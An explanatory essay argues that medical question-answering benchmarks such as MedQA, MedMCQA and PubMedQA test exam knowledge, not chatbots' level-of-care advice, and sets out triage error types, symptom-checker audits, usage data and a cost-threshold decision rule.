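# Why medical question-answering benchmarks such as MedQA, PubMedQA and MedMCQA do not measure level-of-care assignment

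## Level of care and the errors made in assigning it

Medical question-answering benchmarks are large sets of exam or research questions with known answers. AI developers use them to report how much medicine a language model knows, and MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA are three of the most widely used. Level-of-care assignment is a different task, which is to decide, from what is known about a person at that moment, whether, where and how soon they should see a clinician. The answer might be no visit yet, a doctor's office in the next few weeks, or an emergency department tonight. Many people now ask chatbots this question, so it matters whether a high benchmark score predicts how well a chatbot will answer it.

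A language model is a program trained on a huge body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. In-Mind's *Benefits and risks of asking AI for health advice* explains the process plainly. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot are chatbots built on such models. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or cases that researchers put to every model in the same way to compare their scores. Many medical cases are vignettes, short written descriptions of a patient composed for an exam or a study. Each one has a reference label, the answer that counts as correct.

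The reference label for an exam question comes from the answer key. Level of care has no answer key, so physicians usually read the case and judge the level themselves, which makes the label less certain than it looks. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, a study of the online tools that came before chatbots, lists among its limitations that a vignette commonly describes a new complaint before any scan or blood test, when more than one answer may be right.

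### The four-level scale

Recent studies use a four-step scale. Ramaswamy and colleagues introduced it in a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adopted it for a benchmark devoted to level of care.

| Level | Advice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Monitor at home | A runny nose and mild sore throat for two days in an otherwise healthy adult |
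| B | See a doctor within weeks | Knee pain that has come and gone for three months, with no injury, swelling or fever |
| C | See a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | A woman with burning on urination since yesterday, but no fever or back pain |
| D | Go to the emergency department now | Sudden chest pain and shortness of breath |

The levels run from least to most urgent. Linzmayer and colleagues instructed the physicians who labeled cases that each level also stands for the tests and treatment available there. C means that an ordinary outpatient visit can deal with the problem. D means that the person needs an emergency department's rapid lab work, imaging, monitoring and immediate treatment. The woman in the third row needs a urine test and perhaps a prescription, which a clinic can provide, while the person with chest pain may need a scan within the hour.

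At level A, something could still be wrong, but any advice to see a doctor applies only if the symptoms get worse or persist, or if a red flag appears. A red flag is a symptom or fact that points to a dangerous condition and raises the level of care. Suppose the woman with the urinary symptoms later mentions a high fever, vomiting and back pain. The infection may have reached her kidneys, and waiting two days is no longer safe advice.

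Many cases fall between two levels of care, so the physicians on the *AcuityBench* panel could choose a boundary label, such as "B or C", when both levels seemed reasonable. They were also told to treat each case as if a stranger had described it and asked what to do, using only the information given.

Assigning a level of care differs from hospital triage, which sorts patients by urgency after they arrive. A triage nurse can take a patient's pulse, measure their blood pressure and see whether they look gray. The Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale common in American emergency departments, ranks patients from 1 (needs life-saving treatment immediately) to 5 (stable, and unlikely to need any tests or procedures beyond an examination). The index helps decide who goes first among people already in the emergency department, whereas level of care concerns whether they should go there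 at all. A nurse who misjudges a patient in the waiting room can also look again in twenty minutes, but someone who stays at home on bad advice has to notice the mistake alone.

### Under-triage and over-triage

Under-triage means assigning a less urgent level of care than the person needs, and over-triage means assigning a more urgent one. If the right answer for the person with chest pain is D, "see your doctor tomorrow" is under-triage by one step and "rest at home" is under-triage by three. Sending the person with the runny nose to the emergency department is over-triage by three. Nobody can over-triage a true D case or under-triage a true A case, because D is the most urgent level and A is the least.

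Under-triage harms patients by delaying treatment. Someone with a blood clot in the lung loses hours or days in which treatment would have helped, and may die. Over-triage gets the patient to a doctor, but the unnecessary visit costs money, takes up a day and causes worry. It can also affect other people. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), a benchmark of the triage advice that chatbots give to patients, cites research that associates crowded emergency departments with delayed care and worse outcomes. One unnecessary visit makes no difference to crowding, but a chatbot that gives millions of people overcautious advice might, and some of the delay would then fall on patients with real emergencies.

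Hua and colleagues also cite research on alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many low-value warnings start to override them. Whether patients start ignoring a chatbot that keeps telling them to go to the hospital is a separate question, but some probably do.

Under-triage and over-triage are rarely equally serious for a single patient, and clinicians by convention choose the more urgent level when in doubt. Linzmayer and colleagues followed this convention in their scoring. They sampled each model five times per case and, when the most common answers tied, counted the more urgent one. But a program that told every user to go to the emergency department would be useless, even though it would never under-triage anyone. A single accuracy figure is a poor measure of a system's safety because two systems can each get 75% of cases right while one sends too many people to the hospital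 and the other leaves too many at home.

### From telephone nurses to chatbots

Nurses on telephone advice lines have long made this judgment using written protocols, which list questions for each complaint and lead to a recommended level of care. The Schmitt and Thompson protocols are well-known American examples. In England, the NHS 111 service assesses urgent problems by telephone. It had recently gained a digital version when Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* (2019).

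Symptom checkers moved the same exchange onto websites and apps. The user enters symptoms, answers questions and gets a list of possible diagnoses, a level of care, or both. Some checkers used the same protocols as the nurses. An article in the Bangor Daily News (2015) passed on the advice to look for a checker that runs on the Schmitt or Thompson protocols.

The first large test of these tools came the same year. Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*, audited 23 free checkers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. Comstock, in *Symptom checkers get diagnosis right 34 percent of the time on average*, gives the breakdown: 11 offered both diagnoses and triage advice, eight offered only diagnoses and four only triage advice. The researchers ran 45 vignettes through them. These came from teaching materials for health professionals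 and from a medical website, and they fell into three equal groups of 15:

- emergency care required, for example a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung)
- non-emergency care reasonable, for example a middle-ear infection
- self-care reasonable, for example a viral cold

The middle group includes both "within weeks" and "within 24 to 48 hours", a difference that matters a lot to the patient. When Linzmayer and colleagues reused the vignettes a decade later, they could assign the emergencies directly to level D and the self-care cases to level A, but they had to ask physicians to relabel the 15 vignettes in the middle group.

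Semigran and colleagues scored diagnosis and triage separately in their audit. The checkers put the correct diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations and somewhere in their top 20 in 58%. They gave appropriate triage advice in 57%. Their triage advice was appropriate more often in urgent cases, at 80% of emergencies, 55% of non-emergency cases and 33% of self-care cases. But they were worse at diagnosing emergencies. According to Fox News, they listed the right diagnosis first in only 24% of emergencies, against 40% of non-urgent cases.

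The tools chose the right level of care most often in the cases where they were worst at naming the disease. The comparison is a little rough because the checkers that gave diagnoses and those that gave triage advice were overlapping but not identical groups. A program can correctly classify sudden breathlessness as urgent without diagnosing the pulmonary embolism that causes it.

Some of that 80% came from caution, however. Self-care is the lowest level, so every error on those cases is over-triage, and the checkers got about two-thirds of them wrong. Semigran and colleagues called the advice "generally risk averse". A tool that sends most people to a doctor will catch most emergencies whether or not it can distinguish them from minor illnesses. Individual checkers scored from 33% to 78% on triage. Because the vignettes were divided equally among three levels of care, a program that gave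 every user the same answer would also score 33%.

Thirteen of the 45 vignettes described the patient from a clinician's point of view and named a setting, with phrases like "presents to the emergency room". Linzmayer and colleagues removed these phrases before using the cases because the setting is a clue to the answer. Many of the vignettes also included information that a person at home would not have. *Importance of Patient History in Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Medical Diagnosis* set aside only 12 of the same 45 for containing no physical examination or laboratory tests.

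Medical Xpress (2015) reported that the symptom checkers, at 57%, were roughly equivalent to the telephone triage lines of primary care practices and better than searching the internet. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites a later review in which unaided laypeople chose the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time across four studies, a range that includes the checkers' 57%. Average accuracy in that review was moderate for symptom checkers, language models and laypeople, and varied most among the checkers. As an example of how wide that variation is, the single checker tested in the citing paper reached 91% on vignettes drawn from real cases where the original triage had gone wrong.

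Chatbots serve much the same purpose as symptom checkers, but they answer in free text instead of ending in a category. Hua and colleagues point out that one reply can mix home remedies, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, which leaves the user to work out what to do next.

### How many people ask

The best recent figures for the United States come from KFF (2026), a health policy research organization that polled 1,343 adults between February 24 and March 2, 2026. In the past year, 32% had used an AI chatbot for physical or mental health information. For physical health in particular, 27% of all adults had used AI to look up symptoms or general information about conditions, and 16% had used it for help with level-of-care assignment, that is, deciding whether to see a doctor or seek medical care.

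The margin of error is three percentage points. Other polls find somewhat lower overall use. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) puts it at one in four adults, or more than 66 million people. KFF's 16% would be roughly 40 million people in the same population. KFF also found that 58% of those who used AI for physical health advice later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Some of the rest presumably did not need a doctor, but the poll can't show how many did.

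Conversation logs are a second source of evidence, and they don't rely on people's memories. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026) analyzed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026. A language model sorted them into 12 categories using summaries with personal details removed. Nearly one in five conversations involved personal symptoms or conditions, and one in seven of these concerned someone other than the user, such as a child or an aging parent. Symptom questions became more common in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed. *Health Check*, Microsoft's own summary of the work (Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah), gives a narrower figure of 10.9% for questions about interpreting symptoms or test results. It also reports that Bing and Copilot together handle over 50 million health questions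 a day.

Copilot's share may be low. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) applied the same kind of sorting to 15,555 health conversations from four countries in the Global South, and roughly a third were questions about symptoms or about conditions and their care.

None of the 12 Copilot categories is specifically for questions about whether to see a clinician. A question about whether a rash can wait until Monday probably falls under "Symptom Questions & Health Concerns", together with requests to explain a lab result. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), another study of health questions to chatbots, does have a separate class for risk and triage, and its first example is "Is this an emergency?"

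## What MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA ask

MedQA and MedMCQA consist of exam questions that were written to test medical students and doctors and that computer scientists later collected to test software. PubMedQA takes its questions from the titles of medical research articles. According to Linzmayer and colleagues, the three mostly test a model's knowledge, its handling of biomedical questions or its performance on exams that lean toward diagnosis, and not whether it can assign a level of care. The questions largely support this, although the American licensing exam behind MedQA sometimes tests where a patient should be treated.

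| | MedQA (English) | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | US licensing exam questions and mock tests | Indian postgraduate entrance exams and mock tests | Abstracts of research articles |
| Questions with reference labels | 12,723 | 193,155 | 1,000 |
| Questions in the test set | 1,273 | 6,150 | 500 |
| Average length of a question | 117 tokens | 13 tokens | 14 words, plus an abstract of about 239 |
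| Possible answers | Four options | Four options | Yes, no or maybe |

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The PubMedQA row excludes more than 270,000 questions that are used only for training and have either no label or a machine-generated one.

### MedQA

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced MedQA, which has parts in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. A chatbot's MedQA score generally refers to the English part, which follows the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). American doctors take this exam in stages called Steps. Step 1 concentrates on basic science, and Steps 2 and 3 put more weight on clinical reasoning and managing patients.

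The MedQA paper describes its questions as a mixture of real exam items and mock tests, all freely available online. For the English questions, the appendix lists three exam-preparation websites, Medbullets, AMBOSS and Lecturio, so most of these are probably practice questions rather than questions from past exams. To stay within fair-use law, the researchers shuffled the answer options and randomly deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four. A five-option version also exists, so two MedQA scores are not always comparable. Random guessing scores 25% on the four-option version and 20% on the five-option version.

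The first example in the paper is a typical question. A 27-year-old man "presents to urgent care", a walk-in clinic for problems that can't wait long but aren't emergencies, because urinating has hurt for three days. The stem, the part before the answer options, gives many other details. He uses condoms with his girlfriend but had unprotected sex with someone else on a recent trip to Cancun. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. His temperature, pulse and blood pressure are unremarkable. The examination finds no sores, rash or tenderness over the kidneys. His urine contains white blood cells, but a urine culture has grown nothing.

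The question asks for the most likely cause of his symptoms, and the options are:

- *Chlamydia trachomatis*, a sexually transmitted bacterium
- lupus, an autoimmune disease
- the bacterium that causes tuberculosis
- the bacterium that causes syphilis

The answer is chlamydia. White cells in the urine point to inflammation, chlamydia does not grow in a routine urine culture, and the trip to Cancun explains how he caught it. Working this out takes medical knowledge. But the man had already chosen his level of care by walking into the clinic, and none of the four options concerns where he should go or how soon. The item does not test whether a chatbot could have correctly told him, at home on the first day, if the pain could wait until after the weekend.

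Another example in the paper includes a level-of-care decision in the story. A pregnant woman near term has a blood pressure of 176/103 and a severe headache at a routine visit, and her doctor sends her to the obstetric triage unit. This is correct and urgent, because the two signs together can mean a dangerous complication of pregnancy. However, the model is given this decision and does not have to make it. The question asks why her newborn son becomes jittery and shakes his arms and legs an hour after birth. The answer is an overgrowth of the insulin-producing cells in his pancreas, caused by his mother's diabetes.

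#### What the questions are about

Jin and colleagues sorted 100 of MedQA's English questions by hand. Two asked for a single piece of knowledge, such as which of several symptoms belongs to schizophrenia. The other 98 described a patient and asked about the case. In the Chinese-language parts, only 25 of 100 questions from mainland China and 31 of 100 from Taiwan described a patient.

The 98% figure for English MedQA counts questions that open with a patient description, whatever decision they call for. The researchers say that such questions simulate realistic clinical settings. According to the paper, the question after the description may concern the most probable diagnosis, the best treatment, the examination needed, the mechanism of a disease or the likely outcome of a treatment. The paper does not give the share of each type. In one example, a 57-year-old man keeps falling while running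 errands because his right arm and leg have grown weak, and the correct option is a mutation in the SOD1 gene. A doctor seeing him would have several decisions to make that are more urgent than identifying the mutation.

Two physicians also checked 100 of the English questions and found enough evidence to answer 88 of them in a collection of 18 medical textbooks that students commonly use. Exam questions should usually be answerable from such books, because an exam has to be fair to people who have studied.

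In *Counting Clues*, Jia, Pu and colleagues (2025) counted some of MedQA's diagnosis questions by searching the final sentence of each of the 10,178 training questions for two exact phrasings. "Which of the following is the most likely diagnosis?" appeared 588 times and "what is the most likely diagnosis?" 131 times, a total of 719, or about 7% of the training set. Of these, 256 are Step 1 questions and 463 are Step 2 or 3 questions.

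The true share of diagnosis questions must be higher than 7%. The question about the man at urgent care would not be among the 719, because it uses the phrase "most likely cause", although answering it means diagnosing him. The other 93% includes questions about genes, mechanisms and drug side effects as well as treatment and management.

#### Answering by word association

Jia and colleagues collected the 719 questions to find out how far a very simple method could get with them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first picked out five findings from each stem, such as "double vision" or "drooping eyelid". The researchers then went to a huge collection of text of the kind used to train language models. They counted how often each candidate diagnosis appeared there, and how often it appeared within 1,000 tokens of each finding. A formula combined the counts into a score for each diagnosis:

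score(*d*) = Σ log C(*d*, *x*ᵢ) − (*k* − 1) log C(*d*)

Here C(*d*) is the number of times diagnosis *d* appears, C(*d*, *x*ᵢ) is the number of times it appears near finding *x*ᵢ, and *k* is the number of findings. The researchers added a tiny constant to each count because zero has no logarithm. The sum is higher for a diagnosis that often appears near the patient's findings. The subtraction keeps a disease from scoring highest merely because people write about it often. The method treats findings as independent, though real symptoms are not, and it ignores findings that the stem rules out.

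One question describes a woman with double vision, a drooping eyelid and weakness that gets worse with exercise and better with rest. "Muscle weakness" appears near "myasthenia gravis" 49,856 times and near "multiple sclerosis" 27,264 times. When the formula combines all five findings, it ranks myasthenia gravis, the correct answer, first and multiple sclerosis last.

With five options, guessing would get 20% right. The counting method got 46.7%, slightly more than OLMo Instruct 7B, a small language model trained on the same text, which got 44.1%. On a second collection of text, the method scored 44.5% and the matching model, LLaMA 65B, scored 47.0%. Both models are weak by current standards, so the result doesn't show that today's chatbots answer this way. Jia and colleagues also found the counting method and the models tended to get different questions right, which suggests that even these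 models were doing something other than counting.

Textbooks, articles and websites have paired each diagnosis with its typical symptoms many thousands of times, and that association is enough to answer nearly half of these questions. Advice such as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" is harder to find by association, because it fits hundreds of conditions and depends on how severe each one is. Jia and colleagues also cite an analysis of 11 biomedical benchmarks in which 67.2% of questions relied mainly on knowledge, and models did worse on the questions that relied more on reasoning.

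### MedMCQA

In India, doctors who want to train as specialists sit a competitive entrance exam after their first medical degree. *MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) contains questions from two of these exams, AIIMS PG and NEET PG, some dating back to 1991. The questions used for testing and tuning come from real exam papers. The training set, about 95% of the whole, comes from mock tests and online practice series.

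The questions cover 21 subjects, from anatomy and biochemistry to surgery and psychiatry. They average 13 tokens, and most are too short to describe a patient. Three examples ask for facts that a doctor either remembers or looks up: which nerve causes meralgia paraesthetica (numbness or burning in the outer thigh), which amino acid the body breaks down to make xanthurenic acid, and which drug selectively blocks the enzyme COX-2.

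Some of the longer questions describe someone who is ill. In one, a mother brings her 10-year-old, who has been convulsing for 50 minutes, to the emergency room. The question asks which of four drugs is the treatment of choice: diazepam, phenytoin, carbamazepine or valproate. Diazepam is correct because it acts within minutes and belongs to the class of drugs that doctors use first to stop a seizure that won't end by itself.

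This is a very clear level D case, and the question depends on recognizing an emergency, which the mother had already done. Most of an hour earlier, she had to decide whether to wait for the convulsions to pass or call an ambulance. A model can answer the question correctly without making that decision.

Pal and colleagues also classified the answers. They took a quarter of the development set, which comes to roughly 1,000 questions, and sorted the answers by hand:

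| Type of answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Name of a drug or medicine | 22.49% |
| Medical procedure or treatment | 18.74% |
| Side effect | 12.74% |
| Dose | 11.24% |
| Cause | 10.49% |
| Affected part of the body | 9.75% |

The remaining 15% or so contains time periods, adverse events and other small groups. Care setting is not a category. Answers such as "admit to hospital" could be counted under procedures and treatments or in the remainder, but if they were common, the researchers would probably have given them their own category. Explicit requests for a diagnosis are also rare. Jia and colleagues found only 642 questions in the training set that ask for the "most likely diagnosis", about one in 285.

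### PubMedQA

PubMed is a search engine for biomedical research articles. Qiao Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) found in *PubMedQA* that around 760,000 of these articles had a question as their title. (Qiao Jin is not the Di Jin who led the work on MedQA.) About 120,000 of those also had an abstract divided into labeled parts, such as methods, results and conclusions. The researchers turned each of these abstracts into a reading test by removing the conclusion, which usually answers the question in the title.

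An example in the PubMedQA paper uses a study's title as the question: whether taking statins, which lower cholesterol, before a coronary bypass reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that often follows this surgery. The abstract describes 221 bypass patients at one hospital between 2004 and 2007, some of whom the study excluded. After surgery, 16% of those on statins developed the irregular heartbeat, against 33% of those who were not (*p* = 0.005, so a gap this large would rarely arise by chance alone). The model reads the abstract without its conclusion and must answer yes, no or maybe, and the correct answer is yes.

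Answering this question correctly requires comparing two groups and understanding a statistical result. The question does not describe an individual patient. A man whose heart began to race at home a week after his bypass would need to know whether to call an ambulance, and the answer "yes, statins reduce atrial fibrillation" would not help him decide.

In a sample of 200 PubMedQA questions, 36.5% asked whether some factor influences an outcome and 26% asked whether a therapy is good or necessary. Answering required reasoning about quantities in 96.5% of the sample. One example mentions a care setting, the pediatric intensive care unit, but it asks whether a severity score can predict how long children who have already been admitted will stay there.

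PubMedQA's "maybe" has a different meaning from the boundary labels in *AcuityBench*, such as "B or C". Two medical students labeled the questions and discussed any disagreement. One could see the article's conclusion and the other could not. They chose "maybe" when an article reported that the answer was true under some conditions and false under others, or when the title asked about several treatments and only some of them worked. Jin and colleagues admit that, strictly speaking, "maybe" would fit most research questions, so they counted an answer as "yes" if the results of that particular study supported it. The labeling scheme has no way to record doubt about what is wrong with a person or how long that person can safely wait.

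### How the benchmarks count errors

The main score on all three benchmarks is accuracy, the share of questions for which the model chooses the reference label. Every question has equal weight, so every mistake lowers the score by the same amount. In the urgent-care question, answering "lupus" lowers it as much as answering "syphilis", although syphilis is at least a sexually transmitted infection. In the seizure question, phenytoin and carbamazepine count as equal errors, although phenytoin is a standard second drug for convulsions that continue and carbamazepine usually comes as a tablet, which is useless for a child in the middle of a seizure.

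Scoring answers only as right or wrong is sensible for an exam, because the options have no natural order. Levels of care are ordered, so an error on the four-level scale has a direction (under-triage or over-triage) and a size (one to three steps). MedQA's options A to D are only labels in shuffled order, so a MedQA score cannot include the direction or size of an error.

Caution receives no credit either. USMLE advises candidates to guess when unsure, since a blank counts as a wrong answer, and warns that other options may be partly correct although only one is best. MedQA keeps this format and requires a choice among the listed options, so a model can't ask the man at urgent care another question or tell him that it depends.

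PubMedQA uses macro-F1 as well as accuracy, because accuracy alone can overrate a model that mostly gives the most common answer. A program that always answered "yes" would be right on 55.2% of the labeled questions. Macro-F1 is the average of separate scores for yes, no and maybe. Each score combines the share of true cases the model found with how often it was right when it gave that answer. The program that always answers "yes" has a macro-F1 of only 23.7%. Benchmarks of level-of-care assignment need a similar safeguard, especially if many of their cases are emergencies.

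All three benchmarks were hard for the systems available when they were new. In 2020, the best method scored 36.7% on English MedQA, barely above the 36.1% scored by a simple text search. The best early score on MedMCQA was 47%, compared with about 90% for the top human candidates. On PubMedQA, the best early score was 68.1%, compared with 78.0% for a single person who answered without seeing the conclusions. Language models have since far surpassed the early MedQA results.

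### Exam questions that do concern care setting

The tasks assessed across all the USMLE Steps include deciding where patients should go, according to the exam's published outline (USMLE, 2020). One of the 13 entries under clinical interventions covers the reasons for admitting someone to a hospital or to another setting such as intensive care, along with knowledge of suitable settings outside the hospital. Other entries cover discharge planning and teaching patients to look after themselves. A separate heading describes questions that mix different kinds of action, so a candidate might have to choose between a test, a drug, observation and a referral. The outline doesn't give the number of questions for each entry.

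Several of the sample questions for Step 3 ask for the most appropriate next step, and sometimes the right step is to do nothing more. In one pair of questions, a two-year-old girl with a fever has a brief seizure in her doctor's office and is awake and smiling half an hour later. She needs treatment for her ear infection and fever, but beyond that the correct option is "no additional medications", and at a visit two weeks later it is "no additional testing". A candidate who chooses a seizure drug or a head scan gets the question wrong. This tests restraint, which anyone who assigns levels of care also needs, but the candidate answers after a doctor has watched the seizure, examined the girl, and sent blood, urine and spinal fluid to the laboratory.

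Another sample question comes closer to level-of-care assignment. A man with diabetes has had an ulcer on his big toe for two months, and a course of antibiotic tablets has not cured it. He now has a temperature of 38.8°C, and the redness has spread to his ankle. The correct answer is to start intravenous antibiotics. The wrong options include switching him to a different tablet and cleaning the wound in the office. Intravenous treatment for an infection like this usually means a hospital, so the correct answer implies a higher level of care than he is receiving now. Answering correctly requires knowing that a spreading infection with fever needs more than another prescription, and that knowledge would surely help if the same man described his toe to a chatbot.

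Even so, the patients in these questions have already reached a clinician. Questions in chart format list the "Site of Care" along with the patient's age. In another sample question, a man goes to the emergency department "at his wife's insistence" six days after a stray dog bit him in South America. He feels fine and the wound is healing. The correct answer is a rabies vaccination, and one wrong option is that no action is necessary. Rabies is almost always fatal once symptoms begin, so his wife had already made the most important decision by getting him to a hospital in time.

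MedQA very likely contains questions of this sort, since its sources prepare students for the same exams. Jia and colleagues describe its questions as typically asking for a diagnosis, the next step in management or a related decision. Neither the paper that introduced MedQA nor *Counting Clues* reports how many of its questions have answer options that name a care setting, and the MedMCQA paper doesn't report this for its own questions. The data are public, so searching the answer options for words like "admit", "discharge" and "emergency department" would produce a rough count in an afternoon. Someone would then have to read the results, because "admit to the intensive care unit" is a choice between parts of a hospital, and far fewer questions are likely to offer staying at home as a serious alternative.

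### The Step 3 case simulations

In one part of the licensing exam, the candidate does choose where the patient should be. The second day of Step 3 combines multiple-choice questions with computer-based case simulations, according to USMLE. In these simulations, as described in USMLE's *Computer-based Case Simulations*, the candidate manages one patient at a time on a simulated clock. Each case opens with a short description, the patient's history and vital signs, and the patient's location, which may be an office, an emergency department, a hospital ward, an intensive care unit or the patient's home. The candidate types orders for examinations, tests and treatments in free text, moves the clock forward to see what happens, and is responsible for moving the patient to another location when appropriate.

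Location is one of the things that count toward the score, together with diagnosis, treatment, monitoring, timing and the order of the steps. The published feedback for four of the six sample cases mentions specific moves:

| Case | Starting place | Moves that lower the score | Other moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung with pressure building in the chest | Emergency department | Home before or without treatment; hospital admission before treatment | None listed |
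| Tear in the wall of the aorta | Emergency department | Office or home | Ward or intensive care: no effect |
| Seizure from eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy | Emergency department | Office or home | None listed |
| Diabetic emergency with a severe infection | Emergency department | None listed | Ward or intensive care for monitoring: part of the ideal approach |

Sending any of these patients home would be a very large error, so the examples show little about closer calls. Under the general rules, however, a candidate loses marks for aggressive treatment when the standard of care is to wait and watch, and has to consider whether a more expensive location is worth the cost. Good decisions made too late may earn no marks. Because the scoring can penalize too much care as well as too little, and takes timing into account, it is much closer to level-of-care assignment than anything in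 the three benchmarks.

However, a candidate starts with measured vital signs and can order a physical examination or a blood test when one would help, while a chatbot usually has only what the user types. As long as the patient is alive, the candidate can also correct a poor choice of location as the case develops.

Each MedQA item is a fixed piece of text with a list of options and one correct answer. Unlike these simulations, it has no clock, no orders and no patient to move. Doctors must also manage the simulated patients to pass Step 3, so a high MedQA score does not by itself show that a model could pass the American licensing exam, although it is sometimes interpreted that way.

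## Why the most likely diagnosis does not settle where to send the patient

Exam questions about diagnosis usually ask for the most likely one. Someone choosing a level of care also has to consider unlikely diagnoses, because a condition with a 5% chance of being present can matter more than one with an 85% chance.

Suppose a 55-year-old man tells a chatbot that his chest has ached since this morning, the day after he moved some furniture. Suppose also that, given everything he has typed, there is an 85% chance of muscular pain, a 10% chance of acid reflux and a 5% chance of a heart attack. If an exam asked for the most likely diagnosis, the answer would be muscular pain, but the right level of care is D, the emergency department now.

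These answers are compatible because an exam gives every wrong option the same mark. Choosing muscular pain earns 0.85 of a mark on average and choosing heart attack earns 0.05, so a candidate does best by picking the most probable option. The harm a heart attack does to someone who stays at home doesn't affect the mark.

### The threshold rule

To keep the algebra short, suppose the man has only two choices, to stay at home or to go to the emergency department. Let *p* be the probability that he has an emergency. If he has one and stays at home, the under-triage costs him c_U. If he doesn't have one and goes, the needless visit costs him c_O. These costs include everything that matters to him, such as money, pain, lost time and the risk of dying. The average cost of each choice is:

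- staying at home: *p* × c_U
- going: (1 − *p*) × c_O

He should go when staying at home costs more on average:

*p* × c_U > (1 − *p*) × c_O

Moving every term with *p* to the left and dividing gives the threshold rule:

*p* > c_O / (c_O + c_U)

Now suppose that a missed heart attack is 50 times as bad as a needless visit, so c_O is 1 unit and c_U is 50. The threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, and the man's 5% chance of a heart attack is well above it. His expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units if he stays at home and 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 units if he goes.

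The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs:

| Cost of a missed emergency, in needless visits | Go if the probability of an emergency is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 200 | 0.5% |

In the first row, both mistakes are equally bad, so the rule is to pick the more likely of the two possibilities, as on an exam. The third row shows that the figure of 50 doesn't have to be exact. Anyone who thinks a missed heart attack is more than 19 times as bad as a wasted evening in a waiting room should send this man to the hospital.

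The rule uses the probability of any emergency, not of one particular disease. Suppose another patient has a 1% chance each of a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung and a tear in the aorta. None of these reaches the 2% threshold alone, but together they come to 3%, so she should go. A question about the most likely diagnosis can't test whether a model has added these probabilities.

### Where the rule comes from

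Pauker and Kassirer brought this reasoning into medicine, most famously in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). They were concerned with doctors who have to decide on treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the classic version with four utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is:

- U₁: the patient has the disease and gets treatment
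- U₂: the patient does not have it and gets treatment
- U₃: the patient has it and gets no treatment
- U₄: the patient does not have it and gets no treatment

The expected utility of treating is *p*U₁ + (1 − *p*)U₂, and that of not treating is *p*U₃ + (1 − *p*)U₄. At the threshold the two are equal, which means that

*p*(U₁ − U₃) = (1 − *p*)(U₄ − U₂)

The difference U₁ − U₃ is the benefit of treating someone who is ill, and U₄ − U₂ is the harm of treating someone who isn't. Solving for *p* gives harm / (harm + benefit), which *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes as 1 / (1 + benefit/harm). For the man with chest pain, the benefit of going is avoiding c_U and the harm is c_O, so this is the same rule.

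The 1980 paper also added a test to the choice, which produces two thresholds. Below the "testing" threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the "test-treatment" threshold, the doctor should treat without testing, and between the two, the doctor should test first. The testing threshold is the closer match for level of care, because an emergency department mainly offers a man with chest pain a heart tracing and blood tests. This threshold depends on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

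*Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching* used Pauker and Kassirer's method to calculate a threshold of 2.0% for acute coronary syndrome, a term that covers heart attacks and the unstable angina that can precede them. In a survey of about 300 Dutch general practitioners, described in *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score*, most were willing to make at most 50 unnecessary referrals for each case of acute coronary syndrome. One case in 51 referrals is also about 2%. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the doctors gave a limit for all their referrals together, while the threshold is the lowest probability at which they should still refer a patient.

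A rule like this sends many people to the hospital who turn out to be fine. In the constructed example, 19 out of 20 such men would go home with nothing worse than a sore muscle or reflux. The pattern is similar in real American emergency departments, where fewer than 10% of patients with acute chest pain have acute coronary syndrome, according to *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk*.

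A benchmark still shouldn't count the other visits as over-triage, because the correct level of care depends on what anyone could have known when the man asked. For this reason, *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026), a study of two AI triage tools, does not use later outcomes as its main reference. Someone with potentially life-threatening symptoms can belong in an urgent category and still never need intensive care after prompt treatment.

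### More than two levels

With four levels of care, the calculation needs a cost for every combination of level and disease. The average cost of choosing level *a* is

Σ P(*d*) × C(*a*, *d*)

where P(*d*) is the probability of disease *d* and C(*a*, *d*) is the cost of choosing that level if the patient has it. The best choice is the level with the lowest total.

Where to send a patient depends on how much harm waiting would do, which is different from how serious the disease is. A clinic visit within weeks usually serves a patient with a 5% chance of bowel cancer as well as a night in the emergency department would, but a patient with a 5% chance of a heart attack can't wait even until tomorrow, because heart muscle dies within hours. Linzmayer and colleagues write that judging urgency means considering what clinical resources a person may need and how soon, as well as how severe the problem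 probably is. A model that sent everyone who might have a fatal disease to the hospital would get many of these cases wrong.

### One diagnosis at several levels, several diagnoses at one

Even a certain diagnosis may not determine the level of care. A woman with asthma who wheezes a little after running, and whose inhaler works, can mention it at an appointment in the next few weeks. If she is too breathless to finish a sentence and her inhaler does not help, she needs an emergency department immediately. The diagnosis is asthma in both cases, so a question that asks only for the diagnosis would not distinguish them.

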